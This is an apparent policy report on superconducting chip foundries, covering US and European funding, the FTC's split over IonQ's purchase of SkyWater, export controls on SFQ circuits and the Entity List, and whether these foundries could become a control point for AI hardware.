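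The companies planned to make test chips and demonstrate SFQ control within 12 to 18 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. The cabling figure and the million-qubit computer are still projections. If the test chips work, SkyWater will have shown that it can make SFQ logic for an outside customer, although the circuits may be small.

A process designed for control chips would also need changes before it suited a fast processor. SEEQC, for example, uses a low critical current density, at which junctions are only about a third as fast as in SFQ5ee. QuamCore and SkyWater haven't published their critical current density, but they face the same limit on heat.

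D-Wave still has the longest production history of any customer. In October 2026 it renewed its manufacturing deal with SkyWater for several years, even though the foundry now belonged to another quantum computer company (Scott (2026), *D-Wave Quantum And SkyWater Technology Sign Multi-Year Manufacturing Deal*). The deal covers superconducting processors, and the companies also plan to use D-Wave's technology to improve operations at SkyWater's factories. SkyWater says it keeps each customer's designs separate from other customers' designs, including IonQ's.

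### The Commerce Department's $2 billion

On 21 May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced plans to give nine companies $2.013 billion for quantum computing under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. More than two-thirds would go to foundries at IBM and GlobalFoundries, a large American contract chipmaker.

| Recipient | Planned funding ($ million) | Main purpose |
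|---|---:|---|
| IBM | 1,000 | A foundry for superconducting quantum wafers |
| GlobalFoundries | 375 | A foundry for five kinds of quantum hardware |
| D-Wave | 100 | Better superconducting qubits and packaging |
| Rigetti | up to 100 | Readout electronics and refrigeration for superconducting qubits |
| Five other companies | up to 438 | Neutral atoms, trapped ions, photonics and silicon spins |

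IBM, D-Wave and Rigetti, which all build superconducting quantum computers, would receive up to $1.2 billion between them, about 60 per cent of the total. In 2005 the NSA's panel had wanted about $125 million to set up manufacturing for superconducting digital chips. IBM's planned award is eight times that amount, without adjusting for inflation.

IBM will use the money to create a separate company, Anderon, with a 300-millimetre foundry and headquarters in Albany, New York. Hoodline (2026) reports that IBM has also promised $1 billion in cash, along with intellectual property, equipment and experienced staff. Anderon plans to supply several quantum computer makers. Until now IBM has had its quantum chips made at an existing 300-millimetre foundry in Albany, so Anderon will start with a process IBM already uses.

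Anderon has announced that it will make wafers for qubits, but its plan does not commit it to making multilayer digital circuits. Its line, like other qubit lines, would need major changes to make them.

GlobalFoundries plans to serve companies that use superconducting, trapped-ion, photonic, topological or silicon-spin qubits, so superconducting chips will probably be only part of its work. It might make superconducting wiring or control chips as well as qubits, but the plan doesn't mention a process for digital logic. The Commerce Department's announcement gives no site, wafer size or opening date for the GlobalFoundries foundry, and no opening date for IBM's.

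In return for the money, the government will take a minority stake in each company. The stakes will be passive and non-controlling, according to Quantum Computing Report. Ownership alone therefore wouldn't let the Commerce Department decide whose chips a foundry makes, but the department could set other conditions in the final funding agreements.

The letters signed in May were not binding. By 12 September the department had completed agreements for up to $100 million each with D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions rather than superconducting circuits, as Scott (2026) reported in *U.S. Government Backs D-Wave*. TechSpot's *The US government is betting $300 million that quantum computing's real problem* (2026) notes that these awards are for engineering and manufacturing, not software. None of the three awards funds a general-purpose foundry.

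Bhaskar argues that new foundries take years to build, equip and staff, while quantum companies need wafers in 2027. SkyWater competes with the planned foundries, so he has an interest in stressing the delay. But Anderon has a head start over an entirely new foundry because of IBM's existing process, so it may be able to supply qubits sooner than he implies. Digital circuits would take longer because IBM would first have to develop a suitable process.

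Defence money supports similar work on a smaller scale. A D-Wave subsidiary, Quantum Circuits, received a second year of funding to improve the materials and manufacture of superconducting qubits. Its project is one of four quantum projects sharing more than $25 million from the Microelectronics Commons programme, according to The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Awarded Year 2 Microelectronics Commons Project Funding* (2026).

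### Executive Order 14413

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on quantum technology, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). Section 6 gives the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to take steps to increase "domestic access" to quantum-relevant foundries that the department sponsors.

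The provision could affect Lincoln Laboratory, whose main sponsor is the Pentagon. The laboratory's SQUILL Foundry for qubits clearly fits the description, and its niobium line may also qualify because SFQ chips can control qubits. But the order doesn't name any foundry, and it lets the department choose the steps, which could range from paying for more shared wafer runs to simplifying contracts for American companies. The instruction covers only domestic users, so it doesn't give foreign researchers a new way to use the niobium line.

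Under other provisions, the Commerce Department had 90 days to report on a plan to study quantum supply chains and remove obstacles to manufacturing. Four agencies had 120 days to plan how to encourage companies to develop components in the United States, possibly through prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product once it exists. An advance commitment to buy control chips could give a foundry such as SkyWater or SEEQC more reliable demand than research contracts do.

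Agencies must also share supply chain information, including information from DARPA's programme to assess quantum computer companies. This could help the government see who depends on which foundry. A separate section calls for agencies to make manufacturing facilities available, where practicable, for a national effort to build a quantum computer for scientific research. If a foundry were short of machine time, that project could compete with other users for it.

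The order provides no money, and every measure in it depends on funds from Congress. It doesn't mention superconducting digital processors or AI hardware. Any benefit to them would come indirectly, through equipment, staff and manufacturing methods that quantum projects had paid for.

### Europe's SUPREME and the smaller lines

European governments are also paying for superconducting manufacturing mainly because of quantum computing. Chips JU, the European Union's semiconductor partnership, funds SUPREME, a planned pilot line for superconducting quantum chips. VTT, Finland's technical research centre, leads the project, which has 23 partners, including the quantum computer companies IQM and Alice & Bob and the German chipmaker Infineon (Fraunhofer IPMS's *SUPREME*).

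SUPREME will offer design kits, regular multi-project wafer runs and customised manufacturing to companies and universities. Fraunhofer IPMS, a German research institute, will contribute a 300-millimetre cleanroom. The partners intend to transfer successful processes to commercial foundries. For now, the plan covers qubits, amplifiers and sensors. The partners also hope to support superconducting logic, perhaps later, but the project's description doesn't specify how many wiring layers or junctions a logic chip could have.

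VTT already has a simple niobium process that outsiders can use. CMC Microsystems, a Canadian organisation that arranges chip manufacture for researchers, offers it on shared wafers and supplies 20 copies of each design (CMC Microsystems' *VTT Niobium SWAPS Junction Process*). The single wiring layer above the niobium trilayer is enough for magnetic sensors, amplifiers and experimental qubits, but leaves too little room for the power, clock and signal lines of a large digital circuit.

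The US standards institute NIST has an SFQ line in Boulder, Colorado, that it developed to generate precisely known electrical signals at gigahertz frequencies. *Fabrication of High-Speed and High-Density Single-Flux-Quantum Circuits at NIST* (Olaya, Dresselhaus and colleagues, 2017) describes junctions with niobium-doped silicon barriers that need no shunt resistors. Lincoln Laboratory and imec want such self-shunted junctions for much denser chips. NIST was already using them in measurement circuits in 2017, but that doesn't show they are uniform enough for circuits with millions of junctions.

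The table compares these lines with SQUILL, Lincoln Laboratory's foundry for qubits.

| Line | Main users | Could it make multilayer digital circuits? |
|---|---|---|
| SUPREME, Europe | European companies and researchers | Possibly, but the line is still planned |
| VTT niobium process, Finland | Researchers who share wafers | No, it has only one wiring layer above the trilayer |
| NIST Boulder, United States | NIST's own measurement projects | It makes SFQ circuits, but has not shown large processors |
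| SQUILL, United States | Researchers on US government projects | No, it makes qubit circuits |

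## The dispute over IonQ's purchase of SkyWater, 2026

In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers for harm to competition, had to decide whether to let IonQ buy SkyWater, a foundry that IonQ's rivals used. This is the only case in which officials have examined whether owning a foundry that can make superconducting circuits gives a company power over its competitors. The FTC's two commissioners disagreed, and the purchase went ahead without conditions.

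### From offer to closing

IonQ announced on 26 January 2026 that it would buy SkyWater for $1.8 billion, or $35 a share in cash and stock, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ to Acquire SkyWater Technology* (2026). SkyWater would become a subsidiary and keep serving its other customers. IonQ expected to get test wafers back sooner and to work on several prototypes at once.

IonQ's purchase of SkyWater was a vertical merger, one between a supplier and its customer. The FTC issued a second request, which is a demand for more documents and data that makes the companies wait longer before they can close the deal. The review still took only six months. The law firm WilmerHale calls that very fast in *The FTC's Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater*, because reviews of similar complexity often take nine to twelve months or longer.

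The FTC normally has five commissioners but had only two, both Republicans. President Trump had fired two Democrats the year before, and a third Republican had left, according to the news site Semafor. Chairman Andrew Ferguson wanted to attach conditions to the deal, but Commissioner Mark Meador did not, and a tied vote is not enough to impose them. Neither wanted to sue to block the deal. The FTC ended the waiting period early, on 28 July. IonQ completed the purchase on 31 July, the day both commissioners published their reasons.

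### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, warned that IonQ could deny its rivals SkyWater's services or provide them slowly. A rival with a project under way might then have to find another foundry at short notice, which could add "many months of delay" even if other foundries were available. SkyWater develops chips to each customer's specifications, so a rival couldn't simply order the same product elsewhere.

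IonQ could also gain access to its rivals' confidential technical information, because a foundry has to know a customer's design to make it. Customers who feared this might share less with SkyWater or invest less in joint work, so the purchase could do harm even if IonQ never misused the information.

Ferguson expected both problems to be temporary. Customers could move to other foundries given enough time, and he saw no sign that those foundries would serve them worse. He also thought the merger could help IonQ develop its computers faster and at lower cost, so blocking it would do more harm than good. A lawsuit would probably have failed anyway. Since 2017 the federal government had lost four of the five vertical merger cases it had taken to court.

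The FTC's staff had instead negotiated an order that would have let the purchase proceed on these terms:

- IonQ's rivals would get fair and equal access to SkyWater's chips and infrastructure.
- Information barriers would stop key employees from working on both IonQ's projects and those of its rivals.
- SkyWater would help any customer that asked to move to another foundry.
- An arbitrator would settle customers' disputes with the merged company.
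- An outside monitor would check compliance, with protection for whistleblowers.
- The company would train staff in antitrust rules and tell new customers about the order.
- IonQ would notify the FTC before buying another foundry within a set period.

As Ferguson summarizes it, the order guaranteed customers equal treatment but not a fixed amount of production. IonQ's rivals could still have faced a wait if the plant were full, as long as SkyWater didn't favour IonQ. The duty to help customers leave dealt most directly with the delay in moving to another foundry, because a foundry's engineers know details of a customer's process that the customer may not.

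### Meador's reply

Meador (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, found too little evidence that the purchase would harm competition. He thought any harm would be limited to SkyWater's existing customers, who numbered eight at the end of 2025. He didn't calculate a market share, but one of the surveys he cites lists up to 40 developers of quantum hardware, of which eight would be 20 per cent. Courts seldom worry about shares below 30 or 40 per cent, and the government's merger guidelines presume a problem only above 50 per cent.

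Meador also argued that SkyWater was not a "must have" supplier, because quantum companies could build their own plants or use other foundries, and several national laboratories had facilities for quantum chips. In his view, any harm would be brief, and customers could protect themselves through their contracts. He thought IonQ had good reason to keep serving its rivals, because no one yet knows which type of quantum computer will succeed, and a foundry that can make chips for every type is valuable.

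Both commissioners pointed to the federal money for new foundries at IBM and GlobalFoundries. Ferguson wanted to protect SkyWater's customers until those foundries opened, while Meador thought the prospect of new competitors made an order unnecessary. Law360's *FTC IonQ Review Unearths A Divide In Vertical Merger Remedy* (2026) attributes the split mainly to how much evidence each man required before imposing conditions.

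### The Pentagon's request

Semafor reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, privately urged Ferguson to make IonQ guarantee its competitors continued access to SkyWater. Michael feared that IonQ would shut out other quantum companies, including some in which the government was investing. His office is also the main sponsor of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so he was responsible for the government's own niobium line while trying to keep SkyWater's private line open to IonQ's competitors.

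According to Semafor, IonQ had agreed to the FTC's conditions but never had to follow them because the vote was tied. Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the companies answered its questions. Ferguson doesn't mention Michael in his statement, but he does argue that an order would have protected the administration's investments in quantum computing.

One of those investments was the award to D-Wave. The Commerce Department completed it on 8 September, more than five weeks after IonQ took ownership of SkyWater, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with D-Wave* (2026). The government therefore took a stake in a company that relied on a competitor's plant, without the guarantee of access that Michael had wanted.

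### How the arguments apply to niobium circuits

Meador's case depends on counting together the plants for every kind of quantum computer. He notes that superconducting, trapped-ion, photonic and other designs each need different chips and manufacturing techniques, and he treats this variety as a sign of healthy competition. But this variety also means many of the plants can't replace one another. For example, a company that needs several layers of niobium wiring can't get them from a photonics foundry.

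Niobium circuits have far fewer alternative suppliers. Besides SkyWater, the main US lines making multilayer niobium circuits for outsiders are at Lincoln Laboratory and SEEQC. Lincoln Laboratory puts government work first and can't develop a process for a customer under its test agreements. SEEQC's plant is small, and the company has doubts about its own finances. SkyWater could therefore have a large share of the commercial capacity for these circuits, even if its share of all quantum chipmaking is small. The three haven't published comparable output figures, so SkyWater's share of niobium capacity can't be calculated.

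However, few of SkyWater's customers need niobium circuits. Quantum Computing Report's *IonQ to Acquire SkyWater Technology in $1.8 Billion Vertical Integration Transaction* names five quantum companies besides IonQ that use the foundry: D-Wave, EeroQ, Silicon Quantum Computing, PsiQuantum and QuamCore. Of these, only D-Wave and QuamCore build computers from superconducting circuits. Meador could be right about the quantum industry as a whole but wrong about these two companies.

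The new foundries may not help companies that need multilayer niobium circuits much. IBM plans to make qubit wafers, and GlobalFoundries has not announced a process for digital logic. Both commissioners assumed that customers would have good alternatives to SkyWater within a few years, but these companies could wait longer.

Ferguson's estimate of the delay also has weak public support. He gives no example of a quantum company that changed foundries and no figure more exact than "many months". His footnotes cite a trade association's 2021 article on why chip production takes time to expand, and an investment website's article on the government's quantum funding. The FTC's staff may have found better evidence, but their investigation is confidential.

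Other projects suggest that his estimate is reasonable for niobium circuits. QuamCore and SkyWater allowed 12 to 18 months to develop a process and demonstrate SFQ control of qubits. A company that already had a working process could probably move it to a new plant faster, but the plant would have to adapt the process to its machines, make test wafers and check that the junctions or wiring still behaved as designed. SEEQC, which has an established process, typically takes six weeks to make a chip with four niobium layers, so three rounds of corrections would take more than four months.

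### What D-Wave did

D-Wave was worried about the purchase from the start. In February 2026 its chief executive, Alan Baratz, told investors that IonQ and SkyWater were "saying all the right things" about continuing to work with D-Wave. But he added that "we are skeptical and we are concerned", and that D-Wave was looking for other foundries, according to its *4Q25 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Baratz also said that SkyWater makes only the wiring of D-Wave's annealing processors. D-Wave makes the Josephson junctions in its own research facilities because it considers them the most sensitive part of the technology. SkyWater describes its work as "integral in producing the qubits". Both accounts can be true, since a D-Wave qubit needs both wiring and junctions. But if D-Wave has always divided the work this way, its million-junction processors are evidence of how well SkyWater makes niobium wiring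 and provide little evidence about whether the plant can make junctions.

This arrangement limits what IonQ could learn by owning SkyWater, because D-Wave can keep its junction process to itself. It would also make it easier for D-Wave to switch foundries, since a new one would only have to learn to make the wiring. But D-Wave still can't finish a processor without that wiring, so IonQ could delay production.

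Such a delay would not have caused the main harm Ferguson feared. He was concerned about the race to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which corrects its own errors well enough to run long calculations. D-Wave is developing one as well as its annealers, but Baratz said SkyWater has no part in the fault-tolerant work.

A delay would instead affect the annealers, which D-Wave's present business depends on. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), D-Wave put the price of an annealer at $20 million to $40 million and expected to ship two in the last quarter of the year. Its total revenue in the first half was $5.9 million. It also planned a 20,000-qubit annealer for 2029, so it needed a reliable supplier for years. The call took place on 6 August, six days after IonQ completed the purchase, but no executive or analyst mentioned SkyWater.

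D-Wave renewed its agreement with SkyWater in October, perhaps because IonQ had reassured it or because it had found no good alternative. It could probably have afforded an alternative, since it had $546 million in cash and securities at the end of June. In his report of the deal, Scott doesn't mention a second foundry or say whether D-Wave obtained guaranteed capacity or delivery dates. Such guarantees would give D-Wave some of the protection that Ferguson had wanted the FTC to provide.

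SkyWater's launch of the SC250 process and its agreement with Qolab, both in September, also fit Meador's prediction that IonQ would keep the foundry open. But all this evidence comes from the first three months after the purchase, and outsiders could not easily tell if SkyWater were serving IonQ's rivals more slowly. The customers also depend largely on their contracts and SkyWater's promises. Thomas Sonderman, who runs SkyWater, now reports to IonQ's chief executive, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Completes Acquisition of SkyWater Technology*.

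### Delay as leverage

The dispute was over IonQ's power to delay its rivals. Neither commissioner thought it could shut them out permanently. That power depends on how long a customer needs to change foundries and how much it would lose in the meantime. A foundry's owner can delay a customer without refusing its business, by putting its own wafers first and blaming the wait on a broken machine or a bad batch. This is one reason the proposed order included an outside monitor.

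Customers can reduce the risk if they have time to prepare. D-Wave had six months between the offer and the closing, kept control of its junctions and had enough money to pay another foundry to learn its process. QuamCore is in a weaker position because SkyWater is developing its whole SFQ process. If QuamCore had to leave, it might have to repeat much of that work elsewhere. Of SkyWater's known customers, QuamCore has the project closest to a superconducting digital processor, so IonQ's leverage may be greatest over the kind of circuit that matters most for AI hardware.

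Even so, the case provides little evidence about AI hardware. The FTC investigated quantum computing, and neither commissioner considered superconducting AI processors. SkyWater has not shown that it can make a large digital circuit, and none of its announced superconducting customers is building an AI processor. A delay of several months may put a quantum company behind close competitors, but an AI developer waiting for superconducting chips could keep using silicon.

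## Export controls on superconducting circuits

US law already requires a licence to send almost any superconducting digital chip to China, however small. The rule comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member puts the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

### The limit of 10⁻¹⁴ joule

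Wassenaar entry 3.A.1.d and the matching entry in US law, 3A001.d, cover superconducting circuits. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, part of the US government's online copy of its regulations, gives the US wording in force in August 2026. The entry applies to digital circuits with superconducting gates if a gate's delay multiplied by its power use is less than 10⁻¹⁴ joule. It also applies to superconducting circuits that use very sharp resonances to select frequencies.

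SFQ circuits are far below this limit. For junctions with a critical current of 0.1 milliampere:

- One junction switching once uses 2×10⁻¹⁹ J, 50,000 times below the limit.
- A gate in which ten junctions switch uses 2×10⁻¹⁸ J, 5,000 times below.
- A classic SFQ gate also loses power in its supply resistors. With ten junctions, a 2.5-millivolt supply and a delay of 10 picoseconds, the product is 1.75 µW × 10 ps ≈ 1.8×10⁻¹⁷ J, about 570 times below.

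AQFP gates, at about 10⁻²⁰ J, are a million times below it.

The limit was already in US regulations in the 1990s, and it exempted hardly any superconducting circuits even then. Japan's ETL-JC1 computer used about 0.3 microwatts per junction. At that power, a gate with ten junctions would have been exempt only if it took more than 3.5 nanoseconds to switch, about as long as IBM's test system needed for ten levels of logic. The entry has no minimum number of gates, so it covers a test circuit of 100 junctions as well as a large processor.

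Other parts of 3A001 may also apply. One covers microprocessors and some memory chips rated to work below −55 °C, which would include a processor built to run at 4 kelvin. Another covers custom chips whose function the manufacturer doesn't know, if they run above 3 GHz or have a gate delay under 20 picoseconds, so a foundry can't avoid the rules by not asking what a customer's SFQ chip is for.

Items controlled under 3A001.d need a licence for export to China, but generally not for export to close allies such as Japan and Belgium. An exception covers shipments worth up to $3,000, but not those to China.

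### When a superconducting chip counts as an AI chip

Stricter rules apply to any chip in 3A001 that also reaches the US performance thresholds for AI chips. The main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A chip running at 30 GHz would need 5,000 units that each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle to reach it.

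No superconducting chip is close to this. AIST's process could fit at most about 150 of Yokohama's 4-bit multipliers on a square centimetre. Even if they all ran at 5 GHz and could also add, the result would be:

2 × (150 × 5×10⁹ ÷ 10¹²) × 4 = 6

The factor of 2 is there because the rule counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The chip would be 800 times below the threshold.

A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips that also have a high performance density, which is performance divided by chip area. But the regulation counts only the area of chips made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced silicon. A superconducting chip has no transistors, so its counted area is zero and its performance density is undefined. It is therefore unclear whether a superconducting chip with performance between 1,600 and 4,800 would count as an AI chip, although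 3A001.d would still cover it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, formally ended a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. BIS kept the requirement for China and other countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

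The new rule also covers remote access. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined performance of 12 million. imec's proposed shoebox computer would score 320 million, so four of its 100 boards would exceed the threshold.

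Silicon foundries also have to presume that certain advanced logic chips are AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to do so. The presumption applies to chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, so it doesn't appear to cover superconducting chips. A superconducting foundry would have to work out from the customer's design whether a chip reached the AI thresholds.

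### Knowledge, tools and published research

*Technical Proposals*, a set of suggested additions to the EU list, explains that where the Wassenaar list includes a product, it generally also includes the software and technology for developing or producing it. For a superconducting chip, this can include unpublished oxidation settings, a foundry's design rules or a chip layout. An American company that emails a layout to a foreign foundry may therefore need a licence even though no chip has crossed a border. SEEQC may also need one when it transfers its process to ITRI in Taiwan.

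The technology controls are broader than the chip controls in one respect. Entry 3E003 has long covered technology for making superconducting electronic devices in general, with no energy limit, so it can apply to qubits and sensors as well as digital logic.

US law also treats sharing some technical information inside the country as an export. If an engineer in New York shows a controlled process recipe to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, this counts as an export to China. The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are US permanent residents. A foundry that employs foreign engineers may therefore need licences to share controlled technology with them.

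Published information is exempt, and so are the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists intend to publish and that isn't subject to any secrecy restrictions they have accepted. Lincoln Laboratory's engineers have published many details of SFQ5ee, including film thicknesses and the order of the main steps, and anyone may use them. Neither exemption covers unpublished information that a foundry supplies for a research project, even if the researchers plan to publish their results. Physical goods aren't exempt either, so a chip made for a university paper still needs a licence if 3A001.d applies to it.

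Production tools have their own entries on the control lists, which mostly describe semiconductor machines by what they can do. A sputtering machine doesn't need a licence simply because it deposits niobium. Since superconducting lines use fairly old types of silicon chipmaking tools, whether a machine needs a licence often depends more on the buyer than on its specifications.

### The quantum rules of September 2024

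On 6 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added quantum technologies to the US export control list. BIS acknowledged that the Wassenaar group had not agreed to control them, but several partner countries had adopted similar rules. The new entries have a 9 as their third character, as in 3A901, and most of the quantum items need a licence for every destination. *US expands controls on quantum semiconductor tech to secure industry leadership* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) describes an exception for a small group of countries with matching controls.

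The table shows how the main US entries apply to digital SFQ circuits.

| Entry | What it covers | Does it cover digital SFQ circuits? |
|---|---|---|
| 3A001.d | Superconducting logic below 10⁻¹⁴ J per gate | Yes, almost all of them |
| 3A001.z | Chips in 3A001 that reach the AI thresholds | Only processors far larger than any yet made |
| 3A901 | Silicon CMOS chips for 4.5 K or below, and some low-noise amplifiers | No, but it covers silicon chips that work beside them |
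| 3A904 | Some refrigerators | No, but it covers some of the refrigerators they use |
| 4A906 | Quantum computers | Not digital processors, but possibly control chips for qubits |

Qubit control chips may fall under the new quantum rules, which cover more than complete computers. JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* includes related equipment in its summary of the quantum items. A chip that SEEQC designed for a particular quantum computer might need a licence under these rules as well as under 3A001.d.

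The new entries have the odd result of controlling the silicon chips that support an SFQ processor more strictly than the processor itself. Engineers may want to put ordinary silicon memory or interface chips next to the processor at 4 kelvin. Those chips need a licence, or an exception, for every destination, while the SFQ processor can go to many allied countries without one.

For cooling to about 4 kelvin, the refrigerator entry covers only two-stage pulse-tube coolers that can remove at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin. A research chip that gives off a few milliwatts could use a smaller cooler. imec's proposed computer would give off about a kilowatt and would probably need a helium refrigeration plant instead of a pulse-tube cooler. The entry therefore covers medium-sized laboratory systems more clearly than the smallest or largest ones.

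Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* notes that the rule added exclusions for sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. JD Supra adds that some of these transfers must be reported to the government. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on how its policy on such sharing should work for quantum technology.

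### Europe and Japan

The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) includes the Wassenaar entries and applies directly in every member state, so Belgium and the Netherlands share the same basic rules. Belgium's regional governments issue the licences, so imec would apply to the government of Flanders.

The current EU list took effect on 15 November 2025. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) links the list's Wassenaar entries to the December 2024 edition. The EU also went beyond Wassenaar, as the United States had done. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update includes controls that EU members supported but the international groups could not adopt unanimously. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia is a member.

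These EU-only entries have a 5 as their third character. Hamamoto's *EU 500-Series Controls Explained* gives the example of 4A506, which appears to be the counterpart of the American 4A906. Mondaq describes the update as bringing the EU closer to the United States, particularly on quantum technology. The older Wassenaar entry matters most for SFQ logic, as it does in the United States.

European companies can export many listed goods to a few close partners under a general authorisation called EU001, without applying for each shipment. In October 2026 the quantum industry group QuIC asked the EU to add South Korea to EU001 and to issue licences faster. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls* that QuIC gave no data on how long licences take. The request therefore shows that companies object to the procedure, but not how much it delays them.

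Japan also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and applies its list through national law, separately from AIST's own screening of customers.

### SIMIT and the Entity List

The United States can also restrict sales to particular organisations by putting them on its Entity List. SIMIT has been on the list since 9 May 2024. *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added 37 Chinese organisations, 22 of them for buying or trying to buy American goods to advance China's quantum technology. BIS cited the danger of quantum technology's military uses. It did not mention SIMIT's superconducting computer research or identify the goods SIMIT had sought.

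The listing covers everything subject to US export rules, including goods that would not normally need a licence. Officials review licence applications under a presumption of denial, so they normally refuse them. SIMIT measured its Nb04 films with instruments from two American companies, and an exporter would now need a licence to send it even a spare part for those instruments. The listing doesn't stop SIMIT from using equipment it already has. It applies to foreign-made goods only in some cases, such as when they contain enough American parts or technology.

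BIS didn't list the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences in that rule, but it did name several of the academy's other institutes. They include the Institute of Physics in Beijing, where Zheng Dongning works, and two quantum research centres. Several other organisations on the list could support superconducting electronics:

- the 16th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, also known as the Hefei Institute of Low-Temperature Electronics
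- Origin Quantum, which has its own line for qubit chips
- the University of Science and Technology of China
- CSIC Pride, a cryogenics company in Nanjing

The rule did not add Nanjing University, the National Institute of Metrology or the Purple Mountain Observatory, although all three contributed to China's national review of superconducting electronics.

The 2024 additions were part of a longer series. BIS listed a quantum laboratory in Hefei and the company QuantumCTek in November 2021, according to Quantum Computing Report. Kharon reports that BIS added the National Time Service Center in September 2025, partly because of the center's quantum work. FEOC Platform's *Chinese Academy of Sciences’ Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology*, a page that compiles government records, also includes SIMIT's listing.

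### A Chinese university orders a chip

Suppose a Chinese university that is not on the Entity List wants SEEQC to make a small SFQ circuit in New York. The university first needs the foundry's design rules. If SEEQC hasn't published them, sending them to China is an export of technology and probably needs a licence. The university could base its layout on published papers instead, but the layout might not meet the foundry's rules.

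US export law doesn't stop the university from sending its finished design to New York, although Chinese law might. Making the chip in New York isn't an export. But if SEEQC's engineers explain how to change the layout to suit their process, their advice could include controlled technology.

SEEQC then needs a licence to ship the chip, because 3A001.d applies whether the chip has 100 junctions or 100,000. A research chip's low price doesn't exempt it, because the $3,000 exception excludes China. The university's plan to publish doesn't exempt it either, because the research exemption covers information, not goods. BIS could still approve the shipment after considering who would use the chip and for what purpose.

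SEEQC might avoid shipping the chip by testing it in New York and sending back the measurements. A record of whether the circuit worked would probably reveal little about how to make it. Detailed data on the junctions could reveal more, so SEEQC would have to check the data before sending it.

The outcome would be very different for the University of Science and Technology of China because it is on the Entity List. BIS would start from a presumption of denial, even for a chip that 3A001.d didn't cover. If the university ordered from AIST instead, Japanese law would govern the export, and US law would apply only if the chip or the technology behind it had a sufficient connection to the United States.

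## Could the foundries become a control point for AI hardware?

A company that wanted a large superconducting digital chip would have very few places to order it. That doesn't yet give the foundries any power over AI, because none of them makes superconducting AI processors in quantity and AI developers can use silicon chips instead. The foundries would matter more if their chips became much denser and clearly better than silicon ones, but by then ordinary chip factories might be able to make them too.

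### Who controls the lines today

| Line | Operator | Main source of money | Country | Wafer (mm) | Highest density shown (junctions per cm²) | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT, for the US government | Pentagon | United States | 200 | 15 million | Mostly users with a US government sponsor |
| SEEQC, Elmsford | SEEQC | Private investors | United States | 150 | Not published | Paying customers |
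| SkyWater, Bloomington | SkyWater, a subsidiary of IonQ | Customers | United States | 200 | Not published | Paying customers |
| SIMIT, Shanghai | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Chinese state | China | 100 | 65,000 | No published terms |
| Qufab, Tsukuba | AIST | Japanese state | Japan | 100 | 41,000 | Researchers from any country, after screening |
| imec, Leuven | imec | imec and public bodies, some of them American | Belgium | 300 | 3.8 million (design density) | Selected partners |

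The densities come from different kinds of circuit, so they are only a rough guide to what each fabrication line can do. Lincoln Laboratory's figure is for a tightly packed shift register. AIST's figure is for the Yokohama multiplier, which has 1,624 junctions in 4 mm², according to Johnson. AIST's process could pack simple cells about six times as densely.

Most of the field is still under government control. Governments pay for the lines at Lincoln Laboratory, SIMIT and AIST, and they contribute to imec's work. Only Lincoln Laboratory is clearly under defence control. The Pentagon controls its line, which has the best record in large digital circuits of any in America, but private companies own the two American lines that sell to anyone who can pay. The Pentagon has approved SkyWater for defence work, but it reportedly failed to secure guarantees of access for IonQ's rivals when IonQ bought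 SkyWater.

### Four tests for a control point

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through its hardware because a few companies dominate the supply chain, whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, large installations are easy to find, and computing power is easy to measure. The argument is about silicon data-centre chips, and it fits superconducting chips less well.

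AI developers don't need superconducting chips yet, so the foundries that make them have no power over those developers. Supply is concentrated, though, as it is in advanced silicon, where the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below in 2020. Lincoln Laboratory is the only superconducting foundry known to have made a working circuit of several hundred thousand junctions entirely on its own line. (D-Wave's processors are larger, but D-Wave makes the junctions and SkyWater makes the wiring.) For circuits of a few thousand junctions, a designer could also try AIST or SEEQC.

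A foundry can exclude a customer by refusing an order, and a government can do so by refusing an export licence. Both methods work well for finished chips but less well for the knowledge of how to make them. Sastry and colleagues contrast hardware with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy after publication. A foundry's process falls between the two, since others can copy a published recipe but still need the skill to use it.

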